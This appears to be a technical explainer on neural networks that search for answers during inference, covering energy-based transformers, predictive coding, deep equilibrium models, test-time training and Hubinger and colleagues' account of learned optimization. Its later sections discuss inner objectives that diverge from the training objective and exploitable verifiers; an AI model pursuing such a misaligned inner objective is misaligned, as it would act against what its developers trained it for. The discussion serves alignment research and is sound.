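# Safety properties of neural networks that optimize during inference

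## Computing an answer in one pass and searching for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and most networks compute an answer by applying that function to the input once. Others start with a guess and improve it step by step, each time lowering a score that measures how badly the guess fits the input, and return the guess they have after the last step. Engineers have built such networks to label documents, solve Sudoku puzzles, plan robot movements and, more recently, generate language.

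The safety debate about these networks centres on the score, which is an objective that operates while the network runs. If engineers deliberately built the score in, they know where to find it. The score may be the wrong objective, in which case the network searches for wrong answers.

### One pass

Inference means running a trained network on an input to get an output. In a feedforward network, inference is one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing every negative number with zero), and passes the output to the next layer. Because the layers are fixed, a blurred photograph of a cat takes as much computation as a sharp one.

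The transformers behind most chatbots also work this way, making one pass for each token (a word or piece of a word). A chatbot that writes out long reasoning before it answers makes more passes, but Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* that each token still gets the same fixed amount of computation.

A network's weights come from training. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which multiplies its input x to give the output. The right answer is always twice the input, and the training data consist of one pair, with input 1 and answer 2. The training loss measures the network's error on this pair, here as half the squared error, ½(w − 2)². At w = 0, the loss is 2 and its slope is −2, so raising w lowers the loss. At each step, gradient descent subtracts the slope times a chosen step size from w. With a step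 size of 0.5, w goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 1.75, and on towards 2.

Real training does this to billions of weights at once. When training ends, the weights stop changing. From then on, the small network only multiplies its input by 2, so an input of 7 returns 14.

### Gradient descent on the answer

Nothing in that procedure requires the moving number to be a weight. It could be the answer.

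To search for an answer this way, the network takes in a candidate answer along with the input and returns an energy, a single number that is lower when the two fit together better. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gives the classic division between inference and learning. Inference holds the observed variables fixed and looks for values of the others that minimize the energy, while learning finds a good energy function.

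One energy function for the doubling task is E(x, y) = ½(y − 2x)², whose slope with respect to y is y − 2x. In this example, x is fixed at 1, the candidate y starts at 0, and the step size is again 0.5.

| Step | Candidate y | Slope | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.031 |

Each step halves the distance to 2 and so quarters the energy. The candidates are the same numbers that w passed through in training, because the arithmetic is the same. Training changes w, which is then used for every later input, whereas the search changes y, which is used only for this input and starts again from 0 for the next. *Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2015) notes that the usual software computes slopes for both the inputs and the weights, while a search at inference needs only the slopes for the candidate output. The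 searches in that work ended when the energy or the candidate had nearly stopped changing.

Searching for 2x like this is unnecessary, because the formula for the energy already contains the answer and a feedforward network would output it at once. Dai and Du (2026) generalize this point in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. For any feedforward network f, the squared distance between y and f(x) is a valid energy. Its only minimum is f(x), which one evaluation of the network finds. Ordinary prediction is thus the special case in which the search is trivial. The interesting energies are those whose minimum nobody can write down in advance.

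One reason to search for an answer instead of computing it in one pass is that some questions have several right answers. LeCun raises this difficulty for feedforward networks at the start of *Energy-Based Models*. Suppose the task is to find a number whose square is the input x. For the input 4, both 2 and −2 are correct. A feedforward network trained on both under squared error gets its lowest loss by outputting their average, 0, which is wrong. The energy ¼(y² − x)² is zero at 2 and at −2 and higher everywhere else. A search that lowers this energy in small steps reaches 2 if it starts from y = 1, and −2 if it starts from y = −1.

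However, a search that starts at exactly y = 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero. This makes y = 0 a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, but a bad one, with an energy of 4. More generally, Dai and Du warn that when an energy has several dips, descent may miss the lowest, and the starting guess can determine the answer.

The same energy can also be used to predict either variable from the other. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) treats prediction as fixing one variable and minimizing the energy over the other, and either variable can be the fixed one. In the doubling example, if y is fixed at 2 and x can change, the energy is lowest at x = 1, so the function runs backwards and halves y. The step size needs care because the energy is steeper in x than in y. Starting from x = 0, a step size of 0.5 moves x to 2, then back to 0, and so on forever, with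 the energy stuck at 2. A step size of 0.1 moves x to 0.4, then 0.64, and so on towards 1.

Energies can also be added together. A robot planner can sum one energy that is low for physically plausible paths, one that is low near the goal and one that is high inside each obstacle, then search for a path with a low total. Dai and Du point out that a new obstacle requires only a new term, with no retraining. This makes the planner more flexible than a feedforward network that maps scenes directly to actions, but the planner must search at every decision, while the network does its heavy computation during training and then acts quickly.

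### Two objectives in one network

People can write down an energy for doubling but not for "a plausible next word", so training has to find that one. Newcomers easily confuse two quantities here. The training objective is the loss or reward that training uses to select the weights, and the inner objective is the quantity that the network improves during inference. Yann LeCun warns in his lecture slides that "the energy is used for inference, not for learning".

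To train their network, Gladstone and colleagues start the candidate as random noise and take a few descent steps on the energy. They then compare the final candidate with the right answer using an ordinary loss, and backpropagate that loss through all the steps to adjust the weights. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2017) notes that a search of this kind, once written out as a chain of steps, has the same interface to other software as a feedforward network. Both take an input and return a prediction, so the search is visible only in the network's internal computation.

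Different answers can minimize the training loss and the energy, even when training succeeds completely. Suppose training chooses the coefficient w in the doubling energy, E(x, y) = ½(y − wx)², and the search always takes three steps of size 0.5 from y = 0. At x = 1, those steps reach 0.875w. The training loss is lowest when this equals 2, so training settles on w ≈ 2.286. The network then correctly answers 2, but its energy is lowest at y ≈ 2.286. If the search runs for more than three steps, each extra step lowers the energy but moves the answer further from 2.

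The number of steps also matters in real systems, which are far more complex than the one-weight example. Gladstone and colleagues varied the number at random during training. When they trained without this variation, extra steps at inference brought no gain on a test of bracket matching, a task unlike the training text. With their full training method, extra steps improved the model's predictions on that test by about 7 percent.

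### Three questions to ask of any design

Designs that search at inference go by many names, but they can be sorted by which variable they update, which quantity they reduce, and whether the objective and the update rule were each written by people or learned in training.

In the doubling example and in Gladstone and colleagues' networks, the search changes the answer itself. In *OpenEBFM* (2026), a recent design for language, the search adjusts a hidden state until its energy is low given the text so far, and the network then generates tokens from that state. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes how predictive coding networks adjust the activities of their units, starting from the values an ordinary forward pass would give them. The weights stay fixed during all of these searches, whereas test-time training changes some or all of them. These differences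 matter for oversight because a person can read a half-finished answer, while a half-finished hidden state is only a list of numbers. A changed weight also keeps affecting later inputs until someone resets it.

The quantity that goes down may be a learned energy, an error in predicting something, or a penalty assigned to a plan. We learn little from its name unless we also know whether people wrote it or training produced it. In the doubling example, people wrote everything. In Gladstone and colleagues' networks, training produces the energy, while people wrote the rule "follow the slope downhill" (though in some versions training also sets the step size). The rule can be learned too. The 2017 work on end-to-end learning mentions an earlier system in which a trained recurrent network, one that feeds its state back into itself, makes the updates.

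If the designers wrote a search into the architecture, it is built-in optimization, even when its objective is learned. Training might also produce both a search and an objective that the designers did not specify. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

### Two rival expectations

An explicit objective might make a system easier to control, because people could read it, check it against what they want, and change it. For example, replacing the 2 with a 3 in the doubling energy makes the system triple its input, without any training. LeCun is the best-known advocate of this view. In slides from a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) sketches a machine that predicts the results of possible actions and picks a sequence that minimizes both a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal,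 and a guardrail objective, made of fixed terms "that ensure safety". LeCun (2024) summed up the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training developers use to correct a finished model's behaviour.

People who worry about this kind of system start from the same fact. If the objective is wrong, a search will optimize for the wrong thing, and a better search will optimize for it more effectively. A guardrail protects only to the extent that its formula captures what people mean by safety, and nobody has such a formula for most things people care about. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to LeCun's longer proposal, concedes that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone first solves a hard problem about the module that holds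 its built-in costs.

Training the inner objective instead of writing it raises the question of whether it agrees with the training objective, including on inputs unlike the training data. This agreement is called inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues think that building in the search may help, since it may let people specify the inner objective or train it directly, but that the training data still don't fully determine a learned objective on unfamiliar inputs.

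The search therefore depends heavily on the energy being accurate in the regions the search reaches, where training data may have been sparse. Dai and Du say that energies can be combined only if they are accurate in those regions, and they note that an imperfect verifier (a model that scores candidate answers) can be exploited.

Gladstone and colleagues are more optimistic. They blame such trouble on systems that pair a generator with a separately trained verifier, and argue that making one network do both jobs resolves it. Part of their evidence is that the gain from choosing the lowest-energy candidate out of five rose during training, from 4–8 percent to 10–14 percent. They saw that trend on only one of their benchmarks, the bracket-matching test. Picking the best of five is also a very light search, so the result is little evidence of what a heavier one would find.

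An attacker may also be able to target the search. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Attackers often find one by gradient descent too, holding the weights fixed and moving x. The altered input has to cause an error in one pass of a feedforward network, but in a network that searches, it changes the whole energy surface on which y moves, and later steps may move the answer back towards the right one or further away from it.

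## How each architecture searches for its answer

Networks that optimize during inference fall into five main families: energy-based models, predictive coding networks, iterative amortized inference, deep equilibrium models and test-time training. All repeat an update, but they differ in what the update changes and whether it lowers an objective. Predictive coding classifiers don't need this search after training.

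### Two ways to train an energy

An energy-based model updates its candidate answer y by the rule from the doubling example, with a step size α:

y ← y − α · ∂E(x, y)/∂y

Whether a step lowers the energy depends on the step size α. If the slope changes by at most L for each unit the candidate moves, any α below 2/L lowers the energy, unless the slope is already zero. The doubling energy run backwards never settled at α = 0.5 because its L is 4 in the direction of x, which makes 0.5 exactly the limit. Nobody knows L for a large neural network, so engineers tune α by trial and error. Some designs also add random noise to each step, which can raise the energy.

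Training has to produce the energy in the first place, and there are two main ways to do it. One is to fit the energy directly, by treating it as a probability in disguise: p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The search can ignore Z(x), because it is the same for every candidate. Training can't, because lowering the energy of the right answer achieves nothing if the energy of every wrong answer falls with it. Dai and Du derive the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to the weights θ:

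(average of ∂E/∂θ over the data) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over answers drawn from the model)

Gradient descent lowers the energy of real answers and raises the energy of answers the model currently rates as likely. Sampling those likely answers requires a search at every training step, so this method takes a lot of compute.

The other way, described earlier, is to train through the descent with an ordinary loss on the final candidate. That loss has no energy term.

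The two methods can give different energies even on the doubling task. With a search of three steps, training through the descent gave a coefficient w of about 2.286, which made the output right but put the lowest energy in the wrong place. Direct fitting gives w = 2, which puts the lowest energy at the right answer, but three steps reach only 1.75, so the search has to run longer to get there. An energy trained through the descent may therefore not describe what the network is searching for, even when the network's output is right.

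Training through the descent can also bring back the averaging problem of feedforward networks when a question has several right answers. Each search starts from random noise, which carries no information about which answer the data will show, so under squared error the best final candidate is again the average of those answers. Gladstone and colleagues found that their model often produced a blur when many different photographs matched one caption, such as a giraffe with a long neck. They blame the training method, which merges neighbouring dips in the energy into one. The problem is milder in language, because there the candidate is a probability distribution over tokens and can give weight to several at once.

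Gladstone and colleagues chose to train through the descent because they expected direct fitting to fail at scale. In a space with many dimensions there are vastly more wrong answers than right ones, and training has to raise the energy of all of them. About a year later, Gladstone helped to build a counterexample. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, fitted an image model with 609 million parameters mainly by contrast between real and generated samples. Part of the solution was to make the space smaller. The model searches over compressed image codes of 4,096 numbers, where the raw images have 196,608. During training it takes 40 noisy steps,

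z ← z − η · ∂E/∂z + σ · noise,

and then training lowers the energy of real codes and raises the energy of the codes that the search produced.

On the standard ImageNet test at 256 by 256 pixels, this model scores 3.82 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). A diffusion transformer of similar size scores 9.62 under the same conditions. With guidance, a common technique for pushing images towards the requested class, that diffusion model reaches 2.27 and a later one 1.42, so the energy-based model is competitive but not the best. Its training combines direct fitting with two extra loss terms. One sends gradients through the search, and the other pulls the model's internal features towards those of a pretrained vision network. In a smaller version, the second term alone improved the score from 42.8 to 19.9.

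### The Energy-Based Transformer

The best-known model trained through the descent is Gladstone and colleagues' Energy-Based Transformer. In its language version, the candidate is a list of 50,277 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Training on one prediction goes like this:

1. Fill the list with random noise.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities, average the tokens' stored vectors using those probabilities as weights, and feed the result into a transformer along with the text so far.
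3. Take the single number that comes out as the energy, and compute its slope with respect to every score in the list.
4. Subtract α times the slope from the scores and return to step 2. Two or three rounds are typical.
5. Compare the final probabilities with the actual next token, using the usual loss for language models (cross-entropy), and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The last step needs derivatives of derivatives because the chain already contains derivatives. The network also has to process a sequence twice as long, since it includes both the real tokens and the candidates for them. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that each descent step in training takes about 3.3 times as much arithmetic as a training step for an ordinary transformer, and that the two steps in their scaling experiments take 6.7 times as much.

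At inference the weights stay fixed and the model runs only steps 1 to 4. It can run them from several random starts and return the candidate with the lowest final energy.

This recipe, which applies the loss only to the final prediction, is the version that Gladstone and colleagues call S2, and they tuned it to benefit from extra computation at inference. They ran many of their scaling experiments on S1, a more stable version that needs less computation. S1 applies the loss after every step, and gradients don't flow back between steps. It can also take the current step's number as an input, so that each step lowers a different energy function. The search then has no single inner objective that it lowers from start to finish. When Gladstone and colleagues trained the two versions side by side, S2's loss started higher, but it fell at the same rate as S1's or slightly faster as they scaled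 up.

Their main result compares how quickly the loss fell for the Energy-Based Transformer and for a strong standard transformer as they increased the data, batch size, depth, width, number of parameters or total computation. The Energy-Based Transformer improved faster in every case, by up to 35 percent. But its advantage was slight for parameters and computation, which matter most when deciding what to build.

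Despite its faster rate, the energy-based model had a worse perplexity on its training distribution than a standard transformer with an identical training setup, at 33.4 against 31.4. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The energy-based model did better on three of four other datasets, including grade-school mathematics, where it scored 43.3 against 49.6. Using more computation at inference, by taking more steps and choosing among several candidates, then improved its perplexity on unfamiliar data by as much as 29 percent.

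All of these models were small. The experiments on data and batch size used networks with 6 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables, and a check on a second dataset used 49 million. The largest models had about 800 million. Gladstone and colleagues project their trends to models a thousand times larger, trained on a thousand times more data, where they expect the energy-based design to perform clearly better. This is a large extrapolation, and they warn that small changes in the setup can change scaling trends.

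In one outside test on ordinary text, a small model's learned energy was almost useless for choosing among the model's own answers. Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, took an S2 model with 45 million parameters and generated eight candidates for each of 7.4 million tokens. Picking the candidate with the lowest energy reduced perplexity from 44.189 to 44.180, or 0.02 percent, while averaging the eight candidates reduced it by 0.094 percent. This result and the large gains reported by Gladstone and colleagues can both be right. Zhao and Tang's model had much less training than the one behind Gladstone and colleagues' best results, and it was tested on text from the same corpus as its training text, whereas the large gains came on unfamiliar data.

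### Larger successors

Other groups have since trained bigger models. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (Malloy, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) released the weights of an Energy-Based Transformer with 191 million parameters and attached a model of human decision-making to it. The attached model uses its memory of similar questions to choose how many steps the transformer takes, or when it stops.

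The largest successor published by December 2026 appears to be *OpenEBFM*, with 1.03 billion parameters. It searches over a hidden state that starts as random noise, and uses the same transformer to compute the energy and predict the next token. Training minimizes the ordinary next-token loss, so the energy again serves only to produce a good prediction.

The design allows any number of steps, but the published training setup uses just one. With one step, computation per token is fixed, and the "search" seems little different from a few more layers. *OpenEBFM* still scored higher than a GPT-style model of the same depth trained on the same corpus, averaging 44.7 percent against 39.8 percent across 19 question-answering tasks. Some of that gain may come from extra computation. The training curves compare the two designs at equal numbers of tokens, but the energy-based one runs its transformer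 forward, backward, and forward again for each token.

The obstacle to a larger version is mostly engineering. Developers normally split a big model across many processors, but the software for this doesn't yet handle second derivatives efficiently. Each processor therefore has to hold a full copy of the model, so the whole model must fit in the memory of a single Nvidia H200 chip. As a result, nobody has tested an energy-based language model close to the size of the models people use every day.

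### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain, in which each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the next and passes on only the errors. Van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek (2024), in *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning*, set out the machine learning version. Layer ℓ has activities a^ℓ, and the layer before it predicts them by the usual feedforward formula, f(w^(ℓ−1) a^(ℓ−1)), where w stands for the weights and f for the nonlinear function. The prediction error ε^ℓ is the actual activity minus the predicted one. The energy is half the sum of the squared errors over all layers:

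E = ½ Σ (ε^ℓ)²

To train the network, one fixes the first layer at the input and the last layer at the correct answer, and lets the activities in between go downhill on E. With one unit per layer, the update for a hidden unit is

Δa = −γ (own error − w · f′ · error in the layer above),

where γ is a step size and f′ is the slope of the nonlinear function. The unit thus settles between what the layer below predicts for it and what would best predict the layer above. Only then do the weights change, also in the direction that lowers E. Each weight needs only the activity on one side of it and the error on the other, with no error signal travelling back through the whole network as in backpropagation.

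A chain of three units shows both uses of this energy. Let the input be 1, both weights 1, and leave out the nonlinear function. With hidden unit h and output y, the energy is

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(y − h)².

During training, y is held at the correct answer, say 3. A forward pass would set h to 1, where the energy is 2 and its slope is −2. With a step size of 0.25, the first step moves h to 1.5 and lowers the energy to 1.25. The second moves h to 1.75 and lowers the energy to about 1.06. The unit settles at h = 2, halfway between the input and the answer, where both errors are 1 and the energy is 1. Each weight then increases by the learning rate times the error times the activity that feeds into it. The product of error and activity is 1 for the first weight and 2 for the second, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weights to 1.1 and 1.2, and the forward answer moves from 1 to 1.32.

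When the trained network classifies a new input, the label is unknown, so y is free. With the original weights, the energy then falls to 0 at h = 1 and y = 1, the same values a forward pass computes.

This holds for every network of this kind, however deep. A single forward pass directly sets each activity equal to its prediction. All the errors are then zero, and a sum of squares can't go lower. This is the only place the descent can stop. The last layer has no layer above it, so it stops changing only when its own error is zero. The layer below then receives no correction from above, so its error must also be zero, and the same reasoning applies to each layer down to the input.

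A predictive coding classifier therefore optimizes its activities during training but runs as an ordinary feedforward network at inference. If it behaves differently from a network trained by backpropagation, for example by resisting some attack, the difference must come from its learned weights. Optimizing the activities at inference as well would take more computation and, with small enough steps, give the same answer.

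Inference requires iteration when the fixed values aren't at the start of the chain of predictions. In a generative predictive coding network, the predictions run from hidden causes to the data, so the network must infer the causes from the end of the chain. In the three-unit example, if the output is fixed at 3 and the input is free, the energy falls to 0 with all three units at 3. That chain is simple enough to invert by hand, but inverting a deep network requires descending the energy. Iteration is also necessary when part of an input is missing, or when the connections form loops that prevent a single pass from visiting the layers in order.

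### Iterative amortized inference

Statisticians use "inference" more narrowly to mean estimating hidden causes from observed data. Amortizing inference means training a network to output the estimate in one pass, so that most of the computation happens during training. A variational autoencoder does this with two networks. A decoder turns hidden variables z into data, and an encoder takes an input x and outputs the parameters λ, typically means and variances, of a distribution q over the hidden variables that might have produced x.

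The quality of that guess has a formula. For any λ,

log p(x) ≥ L(λ) = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce x from hidden values drawn from q. The second measures how much q differs from p(z), the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Raising L tightens the bound on the likelihood, and the bound is tight when q is exactly the correct distribution. An encoder that computes λ in one pass usually leaves the bound loose.

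Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, reduced the gap by letting the encoder try again. Their network takes its current estimate and the slope of the bound, and outputs a new estimate:

λ ← f_φ(λ, ∂L/∂λ)

φ stands for the updating network's weights. People wrote the objective, except for the trained decoder inside it, and training produced the rule for optimizing it. This is the reverse of the Energy-Based Transformer. In experiments on images, the learned rule reached good estimates in fewer steps than general-purpose optimizers such as Adam.

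A simple example shows why a learned rule can be so fast. Suppose the hidden variable z has mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe x = 2, where x is z plus noise of variance 1. The part of the bound that depends on λ, the mean of q, is −½(2 − λ)² − ½λ². Its slope is 2 − 2λ, and its maximum is at λ = 1. A network trained on many such problems can learn to move λ by half the slope, which takes it from 0 to 1 in one step.

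If the noise variance is 0.1 instead, the slope at λ = 0 becomes 20, and the same rule moves λ to 10, far past the best value of about 1.8, which makes the bound much worse. A network trained on both cases could learn to take smaller steps in the second, but the method doesn't ensure that it will do so on an input unlike those in training. An engineer who wants a guarantee has to check L after each update and reject any that lowers it.

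### Deep equilibrium models

In the families so far, some formula defines what counts as a better state. A deep equilibrium model may have no such formula. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) introduced the design in *Deep Equilibrium Models*. They started from the observation that a deep network whose layers all share the same weights often approaches a state that further layers barely change. Their model goes straight to that state. Given an input x, it looks for a hidden state z that satisfies

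z = f(z, x),

which makes z a fixed point of the layer f. A standard equation solver finds it, and an ordinary output layer turns it into an answer. Training doesn't have to store the solver's steps, because calculus gives the gradient from the fixed point alone. In their language experiments this cut memory use by up to 88 percent at accuracy close to that of comparable transformers.

The solver drives the distance between z and f(z, x) towards zero. This distance measures only how close the solver is to finishing. It is zero at every fixed point, whether the resulting answer is good or terrible.

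The layer's updates need not be gradient descent on any energy function. With two hidden units, for example, the layer might replace z₁ with 1 − z₂/2 and z₂ with z₁/2 at each step. Starting from (0, 0), the state moves to (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.375), spiralling in towards the fixed point at (0.8, 0.4). If these moves were gradient descent steps, the energy's slopes would have to be z₁ + z₂/2 − 1 and z₂ − z₁/2. No smooth function has these slopes, because the first changes by +½ per unit of z₂ and the second by −½ per unit of z₁, and these two rates would have to be equal.

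Equilibrium models usually have no energy because their units influence each other unequally. In a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, the connection between two units has the same strength in both directions, and as Dai and Du recount, this symmetry gives the whole network an energy. Designers of equilibrium models usually don't require symmetry because the model can compute more without it.

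In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) built a transformer that applies one block repeatedly, with each pass designed to follow the slope of an energy function. Each token has its own energy, and a matrix sets the size and direction of the steps. They proved that if this matrix has a certain restricted form, a token's energy eventually falls once the tokens before it have settled. Until then, it can rise or fall. If the matrix is learned without that restriction, the proof no longer applies, and the network may learn another way of moving around the energy landscape.

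On a corpus of web text, the 90-million-parameter energy-based model reached a validation loss of 3.47. An ordinary recurrent transformer, which also reuses a single block, reached 3.45 with 85 million parameters, so using an energy function raised the loss only slightly. A standard GPT with separate layers and 124 million parameters reached a much lower loss of 2.92.

Another option is to leave the recurrent network unchanged and score its answers with a separate function. Zhao and Tang tested this on puzzles using EqR, an existing recurrent solver trained to settle into stable states. They wrote an energy function from each puzzle's rules and used it to choose among 128 candidate solutions. On mazes, this picked a correct solution 99.3 percent of the time, which was every time the candidates included one. Choosing by the solver's own learned stopping score was correct 97.3 percent of the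 time. More iteration didn't always help. After 16 rounds, 99.9 percent of the mazes had a correct candidate, but after 64 rounds only 99.3 percent did.

### Test-time training

Test-time training changes the network's weights during inference. In the original version, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave an image classifier a second task that needs no labels, predicting how far an image has been rotated. Both tasks share the early layers. When a new image arrives, the program makes rotated copies of it, takes gradient steps on the rotation loss to adjust the shared layers, and then classifies the image. The hope is that adjusting the layers to better predict this image's rotations will also help the network recognize what is in it.

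Later work put this procedure inside a single layer of a language model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the layer's memory with the weights W of a small inner model. For each token the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, which are three learned transformations of the token. The inner model tries to predict the value from the key, takes one gradient step on its error, and then processes the query:

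W ← W − η · ∂/∂W ‖W k − v‖², output = W q

This version has a linear inner model; another uses a small neural network. Ordinary training, done beforehand, sets the transformations that produce k, v and q. So people chose the form of the inner objective, but training determines what the inner model has to predict. Sun, Li and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

Each step uses only the current token's error, so it can degrade what the layer stored earlier. For example, let W be a single number starting at 0, with error ½(Wk − v)² and a step size of 0.5. The first token has key 1 and value 2, so W moves to 1 and the token's error falls from 2 to 0.5. The second token has key 1 and value 0, so W moves back to 0.5 and that token's error falls from 0.5 to 0.125. But the first token's error rises from 0.5 to 1.125, which increases the total error across both tokens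 from 1 to 1.25.

*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by minimizing the total error over all the tokens so far, with older tokens counting for less and a penalty on large weights. In the example, if both tokens count equally and the penalty is negligible, the best value is W = 1. With a linear inner model, the minimum is the solution to a system of linear equations. The layer solves this system with conjugate gradient, a standard method that gets closer to the solution at every step. It can stop early on easy tokens and continue on hard ones. The paper's models, which had up to about a billion parameters, predicted text better than earlier recurrent designs but needed more computation at inference.

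*MesaNet* comes closest of the designs here to optimizing in the full sense, because it finds the minimum of its inner objective at every token. That objective is only a sum of errors in predicting one learned quantity from another, and a layer can minimize it exactly while the model as a whole gives a bad answer.

### The designs compared

The table applies the three questions about variable, quantity and authorship to each design. The last column shows whether every step is guaranteed to make progress on the inner objective.

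| Design | What changes | What goes down | Who wrote the objective and the rule | Does every step lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based model, fitted directly | The answer | A learned energy | Training produced the objective, people wrote the rule | Only with small enough steps and no noise |
| Energy-Based Transformer | The answer | A learned energy, which in S1 can differ at each step | As above, though S1 also learns the step size | No |
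| *OpenEBFM* | A hidden state | A learned energy | Training produced the objective, people wrote the rule | No; it takes one step of fixed size |
| *NRGPT* | The hidden states of the tokens | A learned energy for each token | Training produced the objective and can shape the rule | Only with a restricted step matrix, after earlier tokens settle |
| Predictive coding | The activities of the units | Squared prediction errors | People wrote the formula and the rule, training set the weights in the formula | Yes, with small enough steps; classifiers need only a forward pass |
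| Iterative amortized inference | A guess about hidden causes | The negative of a bound on likelihood | People wrote the bound, training produced the decoder in it and the rule | No |
| Deep equilibrium model | A hidden state | In general, nothing but the distance to a fixed point | No objective; training produced the layer, people wrote the solver | There is no objective to lower |
| Test-time training layer | The weights of an inner model | The prediction error on the current token | People wrote the formula and the rule, training chose what to predict | For the current token, with small enough steps; errors on earlier tokens can rise |
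| *MesaNet* | The weights of an inner model | The weighted error on all tokens so far, plus a penalty | As above | Yes, on the equivalent linear equations, apart from rounding |

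## Search that is built in and search that is learned

Engineers built search into the designs described so far. Training could also produce a search in the layers of an ordinary feedforward network, even though nobody programmed one. To check for one, researchers need to know what it would look like.

### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so behaviour alone can't show whether the system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but nothing inside the cap compares ways of doing so, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally not optimizers,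 because the search for low error took place during training.

TreeQN, an agent that learns from rewards, is an example of a network that optimizes during inference. It predicts, in its own hidden representation, what different actions would lead to, then searches the resulting tree to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Its designers built this search in. If the tree has a fixed depth, the whole search fits into one pass through a fixed stack of layers, so a feedforward network can also be an optimizer.

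Read literally, the definition covers even the image classifier. Its last layer gives every label a score, and the program returns the label with the highest one, which amounts to searching through perhaps a thousand labels using an explicit score. Few people would want to call this optimization, presumably because the network scores all the labels at once and never uses one result to decide what to try next, but the definition doesn't require a search to use earlier results.

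A deep equilibrium model is harder to classify. Its solver searches a space of hidden states and has an explicit measure of success, the distance from a fixed point. We can call the model an optimizer, but its objective is then only to finish the calculation, and we can't predict from that which answers it will tend to give.

The Energy-Based Transformer fits the definition best of all the neural designs so far. It has a candidate, a score for it, and a rule that uses the score to improve the candidate. Even so, whether it qualifies isn't always clear. The S1 version may have no single objective. In S2, the search stops after a few steps, possibly far from the minimum, and the definition doesn't specify how thorough a search has to be.

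Hubinger and colleagues concede that "there is no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. They care about search because they worry about systems that push consistently towards some coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is a sign of such behaviour, while admitting that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. So a useful question for each borderline case is whether knowing the supposed objective would help anyone predict what the system does on new inputs, and for the equilibrium model it would not.

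### Why training might produce a search

Training selects weights only for their results. If searching improves those results, training may produce a network that searches, even if its designers didn't intend it to. Hubinger and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show when search would help.

They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The model has four quantities:

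- N is the number of different situations the network must handle, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total number of bits that training can supply, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the network supplies by searching each time it runs.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search.

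After paying f(x) for the ability to search, training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning the network's responses directly. It has to share these among N situations. The search doesn't have to be shared, because each time the network runs it can spend all x bits on the situation it is in. The best amount of search is therefore the x that maximizes

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose training has 10,000 bits and that producing x bits of search takes x² of them. The best x is then N/2, as long as training has enough bits to produce that much search.

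| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With two situations, search is hardly worthwhile. With 200, training does best by using all its bits to build the ability to search, which doubles the bits available in each situation. In general, with N situations, adding one more bit of search is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training, because those bits would otherwise have been spread over the N situations.

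If training must use 100 bits before the network can search, search is worthwhile in this example only when N is above 20. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related obstacle, which they call reachability. Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to help at least a little, but half a search algorithm may be useless.

They describe their model as a toy with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that each situation needs an entirely separate policy. Real situations overlap, so tuning a network for one often helps with others, and the effective N may be much smaller than the number of situations. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a separate situation. For example, two chess positions could count as two situations because the pieces are arranged differently, or as one because the rules are the same.

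Hubinger and colleagues' other main argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, so it may favour search as a compressed form of a long list of actions. In chess, a list of good moves for every position would be astronomically long, while a program that looks ahead is short. They make the same point with a single long maze, where a general method for finding paths may take less space to describe than the list of turns. They add that a network trained to predict people may have to model how people plan, and could reuse that model to do some planning of its own.

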